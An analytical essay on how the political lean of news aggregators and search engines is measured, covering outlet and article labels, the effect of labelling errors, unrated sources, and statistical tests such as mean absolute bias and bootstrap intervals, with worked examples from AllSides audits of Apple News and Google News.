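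A share of 30% means the correlation between an article's lean and its outlet's average is √0.30, or about 0.55. The standard deviation of lean across all articles was 0.95 points, so the typical distance between an article and its outlet's average is roughly 0.95 × √0.70, or 0.8 points. That is nearly as large as the 0.88-point gap between the average New York Times article and the average Fox News article. At each outlet, at least half the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's usual direction.

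Opinion pieces account for much of the spread. They made up 22% of the articles, and 43% of them were at least two points from the centre, compared with 2% of the rest. About six in seven strongly slanted articles were therefore opinion pieces. An auditor can remove much of the problem by using separate labels for an outlet's news and opinion sections, as AllSides does for the Wall Street Journal.

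The remaining differences tend to cancel out over a long list if a platform picks an outlet's articles without regard to their lean, so they matter more when the selection favours one kind of article. Braghieri and colleagues found such selection in what people clicked on Facebook. They took the average lean of the articles that Republicans opened, subtracted the average for Democrats and divided by 5, the length of their scale. The result was 0.16 with article labels but 0.10 when every article was given its outlet's average, because Republicans and Democrats were opening different articles from the same outlets. There was almost no such difference among people who went straight to an outlet's homepage.

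This kind of selection can be unintentional. If an aggregator's editors take court reports from the New York Times but never its columns, a label that reflects the columns will make their list look further left than it is.

### Centre labels hide the most

Green and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from audience data. They had graduate students and postdoctoral researchers judge whether each of 1,000 stories would appeal more to Democrats or Republicans. These judgements correlated at 0.75 with the story's audience score and at 0.55 with the outlet's. The sample deliberately included many stories whose audience was unusual for the outlet, so the outlet correlation would probably be higher for ordinary stories.

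They also tested how often a story's audience differs from its outlet's usual audience. On Twitter, the New York Times had an average score of −0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.59. If 175 shares of a story came at random from the paper's usual audience, the story's score would be within 0.11 of that average 99% of the time (2.57 × 0.59/√175). A Times editorial condemning the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, had 175 shares and scored +0.25.

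Only 5% of stories at the Times clearly differed from the average, but such stories were much more common at outlets with scores near zero, such as Mediaite and the New York Post. An outlet can have an extreme average only if most of its stories attract the same side, but it can have a middling average when its stories attract opposite sides. Ad Fontes' middle category similarly includes outlets whose left and right articles average out. A Centre label, which four of Apple's six stories had, may therefore be the least informative label for a single article.

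Labels for social media accounts have the same weakness. Kulshrestha and colleagues used them because they thought tweets were too short to classify by their text, and they estimated each account's lean from its owner's interests. A tweet that only gives the starting time of a debate therefore counts as Democratic if a Democrat posted it.

### Why auditors still use outlet labels

Article labels suit an audit of content better, but the rater needs the full text, which paywalls and unusual page layouts can block. Braghieri and colleagues had to leave out the Wall Street Journal and nine other outlets because their software apparently didn't capture whole articles. Audience labels for single articles are even harder to get. Only 22% of the million articles had enough public shares to appear in Facebook's data, and a story that reached a front page an hour ago may have almost no shares.

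The main argument for outlet labels used to be that they cost less than rating each article. That argument is weaker now that Ad Fontes' machine-learning model rates more than 120,000 articles a day. The model's scores differ from the human panels' scores by about four points on average, while the human analysts' scores have a standard deviation of about three points. But a table of outlet ratings is still much easier to use, and it works for old lists whose articles have disappeared from the web.

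The better argument for outlet labels is that they leave the auditor fewer choices. AllSides and Ad Fontes publish their ratings before the auditor collects a list, and anyone can look them up and repeat the calculation. An auditor who labels each article has to make many small decisions, and one who expects a left-wing result may label the doubtful articles as left-wing. Using a language model doesn't fully solve this, because the auditor can try several models and instructions and report the result they prefer. The auditor could largely prevent this by choosing the model, the instructions and which text to label before collecting any articles.

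The two kinds of label can also be used together. If an auditor reports the score from outlet labels next to the score from article labels, the difference between them shows whether the platform tends to pick unusual articles from the outlets it uses. (How far such changes of label can move a list's score is the subject of the next section.)

### Labels outside the United States

American ratings leave out many foreign news outlets. Sobhy scored 30 French outlets, but only 15 had ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that puts outlets into left-right categories, and only nine had ratings from Ad Fontes. Sobhy therefore combined nine kinds of evidence, including who owns an outlet, how it describes its own politics, which websites it is linked with and what vocabulary it uses.

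Each kind of evidence is put on a common scale, and the available scores are averaged. An outlet's final score is a weighted average of this result and a score for the political tradition in which the outlet was founded. With n kinds of evidence, the evidence has a weight of n/(n + 2), so four kinds account for two thirds of the final score and the founding tradition for the rest. The communist daily *L'Humanité* is furthest left at −2.41, *Le Monde* is at −0.71, *Le Figaro* is at +1.02, and the magazine *Valeurs actuelles* is furthest right at +1.87.

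Zero on this scale is the average of the 30 outlets, so adding a few far-right websites would move every other outlet to the left. For half of the outlets, the margin of error includes zero, so it is uncertain whether they fall to the left or right of that average.

Two sets of labels can put outlets in almost the same order and still give a list of their articles quite different scores. Sobhy compared a version of the scores that left out Media Bias/Fact Check with that website's labels. The rank correlation was 0.92, but only six of the 15 outlets had the same category in both. Eight were one category apart, and the investigative website Mediapart was two apart (far left according to Sobhy, left of centre according to Media Bias/Fact Check). Sobhy attributes this to Mediapart's sober style, which makes its articles look less partisan than its links with other websites and its identity as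 a reader-funded outlet would suggest.

The French data also show that an outlet label can quickly go out of date. The *Journal du Dimanche*, a Sunday newspaper, got a new editorial director from *Valeurs actuelles* in June 2023, as part of an overhaul by the businessman Vincent Bolloré. Sobhy's vocabulary score runs from −1, when all the articles with a clear signal use left-wing terms, to +1, when they all use right-wing ones. The newspaper's score was −0.16 before the overhaul, +0.30 in the six months after it and +0.57 in the first half of 2024, so a label from 2022 would have put its new articles on the wrong side.

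A single left-right axis may also fit France less well. *La Croix*, a Catholic daily, and *Les Echos*, a business daily, both score slightly right of zero, the first because of its religious tradition and the second because of its economic liberalism. Sobhy tested for a second dimension by running a principal component analysis on four of the nine kinds of evidence. The first dimension explained 88.5% of the variation and the second only 7.4%, and the two newspapers were close together on the second dimension.

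That result supports a single axis, but the test had little chance of finding another. Its inputs, such as the owner's politics and the balance of left-wing and right-wing vocabulary, were already left-right scores. Detecting a split between economic and cultural views would require separate labels for each, such as an outlet's positions on taxes and on religion.

The same problem exists in the United States to a lesser degree. Green and colleagues found that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had an audience score near zero, although it is not a centrist outlet. Henry Brechter, AllSides' editor-in-chief, told CJR that its system was "too confined to the left/right binary". AllSides is developing a tool that would set out perhaps as many as ten positions on an issue, but a list labelled with those positions would no longer have a single average lean.

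## How far does the score move when the labels change?

The raters' disagreement over the Wall Street Journal changes the score of Apple's six top stories. The stories average −0.33 if the Journal is rated Centre, −0.17 if it is rated Lean Right and −0.50 if it is rated Lean Left.

In a list of six articles, changing any one label moves the score noticeably. In a list of hundreds, scattered labelling mistakes mostly cancel out, but mistakes that favour one side don't, and neither does a wrong label on an outlet that supplies many of the articles.

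### How labelling errors change the score

In a list that contains only left and right articles, let d be the true right share minus the true left share. Left articles then make up (1 − d)/2 of the list and right articles (1 + d)/2. Suppose a labeller calls a fraction eL of the left articles right, and a fraction eR of the right articles left. Each left article labelled right takes one from the left count and adds one to the right count, so it moves the difference by two articles. On average, the measured score is

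d + 2 × eL × (1 − d)/2 − 2 × eR × (1 + d)/2

which simplifies to

measured score = d(1 − eL − eR) + (eL − eR)

The first term shrinks the true score towards zero. The second adds a lean that comes entirely from the labeller and is the same for every list.

| True score | Measured, eL = eR = 0.10 | Measured, eL = 0.05 and eR = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| −0.60 | −0.48 | −0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
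| +0.60 | +0.48 | +0.30 |
| +1 | +0.80 | +0.60 |

Equal error rates in both directions make a leaning list look more balanced than it is, but they never change the direction of its lean. Unequal rates can make a balanced list appear to lean. In a list of 100 left and 100 right articles, the labeller in the last column moves 5 articles to the right and 20 to the left, which leaves 115 left and 85 right, a score of −0.15. The same labeller gives the correct score for a list at −0.60, because its errors in the two directions cancel.

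Unequal errors are a realistic worry. In Sobhy's French test, for instance, a language model agreed with the rules less often on right-wing terms than on left-wing ones. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* that a classifier can be highly accurate overall and still get the share of each group wrong, because it can avoid one kind of error by making more of the other. A program that labels every article left is 90% accurate on a list of 90 left and 10 right articles, but it would give a balanced list a score of −1.

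Comparisons between platforms are more robust to label errors than single scores are. If both platforms have the same error rates, subtracting one score from the other cancels the second term. With error rates of 0.05 and 0.20 on both platforms, a true gap of 0.40 shrinks to 0.30, but the order of the platforms stays the same. This doesn't hold if the labeller makes more mistakes on one platform's outlets than on the other's.

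Real lists also contain Centre articles. Confusing Centre with left or right moves the difference by one article, while confusing left with right moves it by two. If a labeller calls 20% of Centre articles left and 5% right, a list containing only Centre articles scores −0.15. In a list that is a quarter Centre, as Google's was, those mistakes shift the score by only about −0.04.

### Correcting for known error rates

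An auditor who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true score:

d = (measured score − (eL − eR)) / (1 − eL − eR)

With eL = 0.05 and eR = 0.20, the correction changes a measured score of −0.15 to 0 and a measured score of −0.40 to −0.33. Jaenich and colleagues call the same correction Adjusted Classify & Count. They apply it to the share of one group, subtracting eL from the measured right share and dividing the result by 1 − eL − eR. Estimating the error rates requires labeling a sample of articles carefully and counting how often the labels used for the score disagree.

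The division also magnifies random error. A random swing of 0.10 in the measured score becomes 0.13 after dividing by 0.75. If both error rates are 0.30, the divisor is 0.40 and the same swing becomes 0.25. When the two rates add up to 1, the labels contain no information about the list, and the formula divides by zero.

The correction can also produce impossible results. Of the 162 Google News articles from outlets on the left or right, only two, or 1.2%, came from the right. A labeller with an eL of 0.05 would label about 5% of the articles as right even if all of them came from the left. The corrected right share is therefore (0.012 − 0.05)/0.75, or −5%. A negative share is a sign that the error rates don't apply to this list.

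A labeller's error rates often differ from one set of articles to another. Suppose an auditor tests a labeller on clearly partisan articles and finds error rates of 0.05 on both sides. On a front page of mostly neutral reports, the rates are 0.10 and 0.25, so a balanced page scores −0.15 instead of 0. Correcting that score with the rates from the test gives −0.15/0.90, or −0.17, which is even further from 0. Error rates taken from Haider and colleagues' 50 test articles would probably be too low for the same reason.

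Jaenich and colleagues faced a version of this problem in search. Most labelled training documents are irrelevant to a given query, while most of the results are relevant, so a classifier may make different mistakes on each. The researchers split the labelled documents into two pools and train the classifier on the first. For each query, they run the same search engine on the second pool and measure error rates only on the top-ranked documents, which should resemble the real results. This gave better estimates than earlier methods on a shared test collection from the 2022 TREC Fair Ranking Track, an evaluation exercise for search researchers. An auditor of Apple News could do something similar by hand-labelling articles from earlier weeks of the same section.

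A harder problem is that nobody has true labels for political lean. Research of this kind usually deals with race and gender, which people can at least be asked to report. An "error rate" for lean always measures disagreement with another rater, so the corrected score estimates the score that rater's labels would have produced. If the careful raters put the centre in the wrong place, the corrected score will have the same error.

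Labelling errors also matter when a platform uses the labels to build its lists. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested this for rankings of people. They took a re-ranking method that LinkedIn had used in its search for job candidates. The method makes each group's share of the top results match its share of the whole pool. They replaced people's true race, ethnicity or gender with guesses containing the errors of five real inference systems. Four of these systems work mainly from names, and the researchers measured their errors on voter records from North Carolina. The fifth works from photographs of faces. The errors were unequal because the systems tended to classify people from minorities as white.

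Ghosh and colleagues ran simulations and three case studies on datasets that included the true groups, so they could check the results. Errors in the inferred groups often left the rankings much closer to the original unfair order than to the best achievable one, and sometimes put a group at a new disadvantage. The researchers advise developers not to use inferred groups to make rankings fairer unless the inferences are extremely accurate. Label errors could have the same effect on news rankings. If a platform adjusts a list until it scores exactly 0 using labels with error rates of 0.05 and 0.20, the formula above gives a true score of +0.20.

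### Moving the line between Lean Left and Centre

The formula describes mistakes on individual articles, but with outlet labels, people more often disagree about where a whole category belongs. Google News took 134 of its 218 articles from Lean Left outlets in November 2025, so its score depends heavily on whether those outlets count as left. In the table, unrated articles have the value 0.

| Coding | Apple News | Google News |
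|---|---|---|
| AllSides' categories | −0.61 | −0.83 |
| Lean Left and Lean Right count as Centre | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| Centre counts as Lean Left | −0.85 | −1.08 |

Counting Lean Left as Centre removes about three quarters of Google's score and about half of Apple's, which reverses their order. Google's left share falls from 73% to 12%, and Apple's from 50% to 16%. A reader who considers CNN and the New York Times centrist could therefore conclude from the same articles that Apple is more one-sided than Google.

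These are extreme tests, since the second row moves the edge of the centre by two points on AllSides' finer scale. A smaller change would affect only the outlets near that edge, such as Reuters.

Both scores stay negative in every row, because neither platform had more than a handful of articles from the right. In *Not just Apple News* (2026), a New York Post story on the AllSides audits, a Google spokesperson called the ratings "arbitrary", but random mistakes in the ratings couldn't easily produce a list with 160 articles on one side and two on the other. For Google's rated articles to average zero, AllSides would have to place them 0.84 of a category too far left on average. The true centre would then be close to where AllSides puts CNN. Some people believe that, but they disagree with AllSides about what counts as the middle of American politics, and more careful rating wouldn't settle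 that.

### What the unrated articles could be hiding

AllSides had no rating for the outlets behind 40 of Apple's 166 articles. The safest way to handle these articles is to calculate the score twice, once with all 40 rated Left and once with all 40 rated Right. The true score on AllSides' scale has to lie between the two results.

| | Unrated | All unrated at Left | All unrated at 0 | All unrated at Right |
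|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple "Top Stories" | 11% | −0.80 | −0.59 | −0.37 |
| Apple "Trending Stories" | 37% | −1.38 | −0.64 | +0.10 |
| Apple, both sections | 24% | −1.10 | −0.61 | −0.13 |
| Google News | 1% | −0.85 | −0.83 | −0.82 |

The width of the range is four times the unrated share, because Left and Right are four points apart. Apple's total and "Top Stories" both stay on the left whatever the missing ratings are, but "Trending Stories" could lean either way. Apple's range also contains Google's, so the ratings alone don't show which platform leans further left. The platforms would tie if Apple's unrated articles averaged about −0.9, close to Lean Left.

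The 40 articles are unlikely to all come from one extreme. If the unrated outlets are somewhere between Lean Left and Lean Right, Apple's range narrows to between −0.86 and −0.37. BuzzFeed is the most frequent unrated outlet, with 12 articles. Rating it Left, as in the Yahoo audit, moves the right-hand limit from −0.13 to −0.42.

An auditor with a small budget can instead label a sample of the missing articles. Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, developed a way to do this for measures of fairness in search results. The chance of choosing an item for labelling depends on its rank, with a weight proportional to

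1 + 1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/R

where r is the item's rank and R is the length of the list. In a list of 30, the first item has about five times the weight of the last, so most of the labelling effort goes where position-weighted scores are most sensitive. When several systems are being compared, each item's weight is its average over all of them.

A plain average of the sample would then give the top items too much influence. Kırnap and colleagues correct for this with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard method from survey statistics that divides each item's contribution by its chance of being chosen. An item with a one in five chance counts five times, because it also stands for four others that nobody labelled. In tests on simulated and real data, they found this to be a reliable alternative to labelling everything or choosing items purely at random.

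For Apple, an auditor might rate all nine unrated articles in "Top Stories" and a random ten of the 31 in "Trending Stories", counting each of the ten 3.1 times. If the ratings of the nine added up to 0 and those of the ten to −8, the total for all 166 articles would be −102 + 0 − 24.8 = −126.8, and the mean lean would be −0.76. This estimate has a margin of error, but it is far more informative than a range from −1.10 to −0.13.

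This works only if the auditor chooses the sample at random. The 126 articles that already have ratings aren't a random sample of Apple's articles, since AllSides has rated more political outlets than lifestyle magazines. Reweighting them can't show how the magazines lean.

### Moving a single outlet

If an outlet supplies a share s of a list's articles and its rating moves by one category, the list's mean lean moves by s. AllSides moved The Guardian from Lean Left to Left in 2024. The newspaper supplied 6% of Google's articles in 2025, so the rating change alone moved Google's score about 0.06 further left.

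That is a small amount, but trends are often small too. In AllSides' 2023 audit of Apple News, 9% of articles came from Left outlets, 44% from Lean Left, 25% from Centre and 1% from Right, with 21% unrated. The rated articles had a mean lean of −0.76. In 2025 it was −0.81, which looks like a slight move to the left. But Weinzierl and Mastrine note that The Guardian supplied 4% of Apple's articles in both years and had a different rating in each. With The Guardian at Left in 2023 as well, the earlier score is also −0.81 and the trend disappears. (The published percentages are rounded, so each 2023 figure could be off by a few hundredths.)

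The Associated Press made the same move in AllSides' ratings, according to AllSides' *Google News Bias in 2026* (2026). Left and Lean Left both count towards the combined left share, so neither move can explain why Google's left share rose from 61% in 2022 to 73% in 2025. As with Yahoo, new ratings might explain much of the rise. AllSides reports that the Centre share stayed roughly constant. If it was near 25% in 2022, as it was in 2025, about 11% of articles had no rating in 2022 and 1% had none in 2025. The left share of rated articles would then have risen from about 69% to 74%, or 5 points instead of 12.

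An auditor can score both years' lists with the old table of ratings, score them again with the new one, and trust the trend only if it appears both times. But a single table can misrate an outlet in one of the years if the outlet's lean changed between them, as the *Journal du Dimanche*'s did.

Moving one outlet across the centre has a much larger effect on ratios. Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources* reports a Media Research Center count of 620 Apple News stories, of which 440 came from left-leaning outlets and 54 from the Wall Street Journal. An auditor who followed Ad Fontes and put the Journal on the right would get a left-to-right ratio of about 8 to 1 at most. By comparison, *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026) reports a ratio of 60 to 1 for a year of the Center's Apple News data.

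The Journal's 54 stories are 9% of the total, so relabelling them would move the right share minus the left share by 0.09. Much smaller changes have made headlines. NewsBusters' *Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March*, published on the Center's website, treats a fall in the right's share from 2% in February 2026 to under 1% in March as a sign of Apple's bias.

### When the aggregator writes its own headlines

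Outlet labels don't measure what an aggregator adds to the articles it links to, such as the headlines that Drudge Report's staff write. Weinzierl and colleagues gave Drudge a score of −0.92 in August 2025, just inside Centre, based only on the outlets behind 218 of its links.

AllSides' *Has Drudge Report's Bias Changed?* (2026) gives this score as −0.91 and adds a second score of −2.56, which a small group of AllSides reviewers gave the site in April 2026 after judging its content. AllSides averaged the two scores to get −1.74, and moved Drudge Report from Centre to Lean Left. The New York Post story describes −1.74 as the result of combining the audit of outlets with an audit of headlines. Half of the weight of that figure still comes from the outlet labels, so it is not a score of the headlines alone.

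The outlet labels had barely changed since the previous audit, while the reviewers' opinion had reversed. AllSides' *Drudge Report* page lists the 2023 outlet score as −0.80. Reviewers from the right and the centre agreed then that the choice of stories largely appealed to conservatives, and AllSides set the overall rating at +0.93. If AllSides also averaged two scores in 2023, the reviewers' score was +2.66, and it moved by more than five points between the two audits, compared with 0.11 for the outlet score.

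Some of that difference may come from the reviewers. The 2026 group was small and may not have included the same people as in 2023, and AllSides reviewed the site eight months after counting the links. The reviewers also considered the site's content as a whole, so their score doesn't isolate the effect of the headlines. Isolating it would require raters to score each link twice, once from Drudge's headline and once from the publisher's original, without knowing which was which.

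One link from 18 August 2025 shows how the outlet score could miss a change of this kind. It leads to a Bulwark item about "Trump's masked officers" using a taser on a delivery driver. Conservative critics of Trump founded The Bulwark, and AllSides rates it Lean Right, so the link moved Drudge's score to the right, although a reader of the page is unlikely to have taken it as support for the president.

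### Switching to another rating company

An auditor can also test a result by repeating the analysis with another company's ratings. The Media Research Center appears to have done this in 2026, but it also changed the question.

In June, NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026) started from the trade magazine Press Gazette's list of the 50 most visited news websites in the United States. The Center's researchers dropped 11 that were aggregators or had no AllSides rating. They then checked which of the other 39 were among the 50 sources that Apple News, Google News, MSN and Yahoo News promoted most in April.

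| AllSides rating | Outlets on the list | Promoted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or Lean Left | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| Centre | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Lean Right or Right | 6 | 1 | 17% |

The article then describes a news feed of "92% left-leaning stories", a misinterpretation of its own figure. The figure means that the apps promoted 92% of the left-leaning outlets. Of the 30 promoted outlets in the table, 77% were on the left, and the count doesn't include how many stories each one supplied.

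In October, Moon (2026) again used Press Gazette's list in *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, but with ratings from Ad Fontes and NewsGuard, a company that scores news websites for trustworthiness. Moon compared the outlets in Apple's and Google's daily top 20 stories with those that Ad Fontes and NewsGuard rate as highly reliable. Reliability and lean are separate ratings, even at Ad Fontes, which publishes both, so an outlet can lean left or right whatever its reliability.

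Moon considers both rating companies left-wing, and takes Apple's and Google's preference for outlets with high ratings as more evidence of an agenda against conservatives. The same pattern would appear if the platforms were choosing outlets for accuracy and the ratings measured accuracy well. The October study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't confirm the June result, because it doesn't replace AllSides' left-right labels with anyone else's.

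A proper check would apply Ad Fontes' left-right scores to the same 39 outlets. The result could change noticeably, since only six are on the right. If one promoted Centre outlet moved to the right, as the Wall Street Journal does under Ad Fontes' ratings, the apps would have promoted two of seven right-leaning outlets instead of one of six. The share of right-leaning outlets promoted would rise from 17% to 29%, and the left's advantage would shrink from 5.5 times to 3.2 times.

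## How many lists does it take to tell a lean from chance?

Apple's six top stories on 6 October 2025 averaged −0.33, but the average would have been 0 if Apple had replaced one of the four Centre articles with one from Fox News. In a list this short, one choice can decide the result. To judge a whole platform, an auditor averages the scores of many lists and estimates how far that average could move by chance.

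### Averages with and without the sign

The mean bias of a platform is the average of its lists' signed scores. The mean absolute bias is the same average with the minus signs dropped first. For n lists with scores b₁ to bₙ,

mean bias = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

mean absolute bias = (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ|) / n

Suppose three search engines each return ten articles about gun control and ten about taxes, and each list's score is the share of right-leaning articles minus the share of left-leaning ones.

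| Engine | Gun control | Taxes | Mean bias | Mean absolute bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 left, 2 right (−0.6) | 2 left, 8 right (+0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 left, 5 right (0) | 5 left, 5 right (0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 left, 2 right (−0.6) | 8 left, 2 right (−0.6) | −0.6 | 0.6 |

An auditor needs both the mean bias and the mean absolute bias to tell engines A, B and C apart. A and B have the same mean bias, although everyone who uses A gets a one-sided list. Only C favours one side overall, but its mean absolute bias is the same as A's.

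### Google and Bing news search

Gezici and colleagues used both measures in their study of Google and Bing. They started with the 74 questions on ProCon.org in 2018 and kept the 57 that had a yes-or-no answer, an up-to-date page on the site and news results on both engines. They submitted each question word for word to both engines' American news versions in private browsing mode, and collected the top ten results from both within two or three minutes. Three online workers judged the stance of each article.

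The ideological scores cover only the questions with a liberal and a conservative side. *Case Study*, a follow-up by the lead author (Gezici, 2022), reports 38 such questions. The original paper identifies the engines only as 1 and 2, and the scores below are its unweighted scores.

| | Questions | Engine 1 | Engine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance, mean bias | 57 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Stance, mean absolute bias | 57 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
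| Ideology, mean bias | 38 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Ideology, mean absolute bias | 38 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Gezici and colleagues checked each mean bias with a one-sample t-test. The test divides the mean by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of lists. A result above about 2 or below about -2 would be unusual if the true mean were zero.

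Neither engine's stance bias passed that threshold. The engines may still have had some bias, since 57 lists that vary this much are consistent with a true value between about −0.06 and +0.11 for engine 1.

Both engines had a significant liberal lean, with p-values below 0.005. Engine 1 returned 52 more liberal than conservative articles among its 380 results, and engine 2 returned 49 more. A paired t-test, which compares the engines question by question, found no significant difference between their means. Lean here means a departure from equal shares for each side, not from the mix of articles available.

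The lean didn't reappear in the follow-up. Gezici searched again with the ideological questions, and the American versions of the engines scored −0.003 and −0.04, neither significantly different from zero. The British versions scored +0.11 and +0.10, a significant conservative lean. The new labels were less consistent than the old ones, with a kappa of about 0.3, and the workers earned only $0.02 for five labels. Workers labelled the results from their own country, so the gap between the countries may partly reflect differences between the labellers.

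The follow-up also involved 36 significance tests. With a threshold of 5%, 36 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time if no engine leaned. Gezici therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.14%. After the correction, the gap in mean bias between the countries was significant for only one engine, and only under the two position-weighted scores.

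### What an unbiased engine scores by luck

A search engine that favours neither side will still return some lists with more left articles and some with more right ones. Mean absolute bias ignores the direction of each list's lean, so these leans don't cancel and the engine's mean absolute bias is above 0. Gezici and colleagues state that an unbiased engine has a mean absolute bias of 0, but that would be true only if every list were perfectly balanced.

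Suppose an engine decides whether each of ten articles is left or right by tossing a fair coin.

| Split | Absolute score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0 | 24.6% |
| 6–4 | 0.2 | 41.0% |
| 7–3 | 0.4 | 23.4% |
| 8–2 | 0.6 | 8.8% |
| 9–1 | 0.8 | 2.0% |
| 10–0 | 1 | 0.2% |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results gives 0.25, the mean absolute bias of an engine with no political preference. This is close to the published 0.26 and 0.22. Averaging over more questions doesn't reduce it, but using longer lists does, and it would be 0.08 with 100 articles in each list.

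Neutral and irrelevant articles also lower the chance value.

| Share of articles that take a side | Chance value for ten articles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.13 |

Neutral was the most common label in the study, and the scale on the chart of labels ends at 45%, so 40% is a reasonable guess for the neutral share. The workers judged 85% of engine 1's results and 74% of engine 2's to be relevant. Subtracting the neutral share leaves about 45% and 34% that took a side.

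| | Engine 1 | Engine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published mean absolute bias (ideology) | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Chance value with no lean | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Chance value with the engine's average lean in every list | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The published values are above chance, but an engine with no preference would score about two thirds as high. This changes little with the guess about the share of neutral articles. The chance values would be 0.19 and 0.17 if neutral articles made up only a third of the relevant results, which is the lowest share at which neutral could still be the most common of the three stance labels. The last row adds the same liberal lean to every question, which accounts for part of the remaining gap. The rest suggests that the engines leaned further on some questions than on others, or that articles about the same question tend to take the same side.

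A t-test of the mean absolute bias against zero, as proposed in *Quantifying Political Bias in News Articles* (Gezici, 2022), is therefore close to meaningless. The coin-tossing engine would test as significantly biased, because with 38 questions its average of 0.25 would be more than seven standard errors from zero. *Case Study* reports, based on this test, that all four engines have a significant absolute bias, but the American versions scored 0.18 and 0.19, which is what chance alone would produce if about half of their articles took a side.

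A better test keeps the number of partisan articles in each list fixed, assigns each of those articles to the left or right by coin toss, and recalculates the mean absolute bias. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often chance produces a value at least as high as the real one.

### Why 100 articles can be worth only 20

The coin-toss model assumes that each article is independent of the others. Real lists break this assumption, which usually makes the result look more certain than it is. For example, a big story can fill several places in one list with articles from the outlets that cover it most.

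Suppose an auditor collects ten articles a day for ten days. On six days, nine articles are from the left and one is from the right. On the other four, two are from the left and eight are from the right. The total is 62 left and 38 right, a score of −0.24.

The auditor can find the margin of error with a resampling method called the bootstrap. A computer draws 100 articles at random from the 100 in the data, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score for that draw, repeats both steps thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Because articles from the same day may be similar, the computer draws ten whole days in the same way instead of individual articles.

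| Unit drawn | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Single articles | −0.43 to −0.05 |
| Whole days | −0.66 to +0.18 |

The first interval suggests a definite lean to the left, while the second includes zero. Because articles from the same day are alike, the 100 articles carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. For a search engine, the unit to draw would be a query with all its results.

Drawing whole days instead of single articles doesn't always widen the interval. For Apple's 166 articles from October 2025, the right share minus the left share is −0.48. The standard error is 0.042 when drawing articles and 0.041 when drawing days, so the 95% interval is about −0.56 to −0.39 either way. Apple's daily mix was steady, with three to nine more articles from the left than from the right on each of the 14 days. If each side were equally likely to be ahead on any day, the left would be ahead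 on all 14 days in about one of every 16,000 two-week periods.

However, the Wall Street Journal, BuzzFeed, the Washington Post and HuffPost together supplied 47 of the 166 articles, according to Weinzierl and Mastrine's table. When the unit is the outlet rather than the day, the standard error rises to about 0.10 and the interval runs from −0.67 to −0.29. Using outlets is the better way to judge how much the score depends on a few ratings. For predicting Apple's score in another fortnight, days are the better unit because Apple will probably keep using the same outlets.

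Neither method deals with stories that last longer than a day. "Top Stories" carried an article about Israel and Gaza on 12 of the 14 days. It also carried six about that year's Nobel prizes, five of them from Lean Left outlets, and most two-week periods would have no such coverage. Two articles in "Trending Stories" appeared on successive days. An auditor with a longer record could draw blocks of several consecutive days, but two weeks contain too few separate blocks for that to work well.

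Google News also repeats outlets and stories from one day to the next. The Media Research Center's *Promoting NYT, Google News Blocks Right-Leaning Media* (2026) counts 80 places over four days. The top article on 19 February was a New York Times report on the arrest of Prince Andrew, and the top two the next day were both New York Times articles on the same arrest. The 80 places therefore don't represent 80 separate decisions by Google.

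Frequent snapshots increase the overlap between lists. AllSides' *Google News* describes an audit in which researchers at Northwestern University ran more than 200 queries once a minute for 24 hours. That makes at least 288,000 lists, but they contained only 6,302 different articles.

### Choosing queries, places and times

A search engine audit depends heavily on its queries. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used neutral queries such as "European elections 2024", because searches for a candidate's name can skew the results. Before the 2024 European and American elections, their automated browsers collected about 4,360 pages of results from four search engines. The researchers counted the parties, politicians and issues in the links and headlines, which is a different measure from the lean of the articles.

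In the American data, 83% of the issues in Google's results were ones that matter more to Republican voters than to Democratic ones. Excluding the economy lowered the figure to 62%. Even in a sample of thousands of results, the measured lean can therefore depend on how the auditor classifies one recurring topic.

The page count also overstates how varied the data are. In Europe, 25 browsers collected 1,455 pages from four engines, about 15 per browser and engine, and many of the browsers submitted the same queries. Damião and colleagues partly allowed for this by testing their main results with a beta-binomial model, which lets mentions in the same group be more alike than independent draws. But the error bars on their charts come from resampling individual mentions, so they are probably too narrow.

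A mixed-effects model is another way to deal with repeated queries. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) gives each query its own starting level of lean, called a random intercept, and estimates the differences between engines after accounting for those levels. A query that returns right-wing sources on every engine then doesn't count as evidence that any one engine leans right. In this model, Bing and DuckDuckGo still returned significantly more right-leaning sources than Google.

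An audit of a search page's news box needs more dates and places than an audit of its ordinary links. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, varied the query, location and date of searches on Google and Bing before the 2024 American election. Location and date had little effect on the ordinary results, but the extra elements on the page, such as Google's news box, changed more over time and between certain states.

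Differences between countries can be larger. Damião and colleagues found that radical-right parties got the most mentions in most of their European data, but not in Google's results in Germany and Austria. An audit of Google in either country alone would not have shown the pattern.

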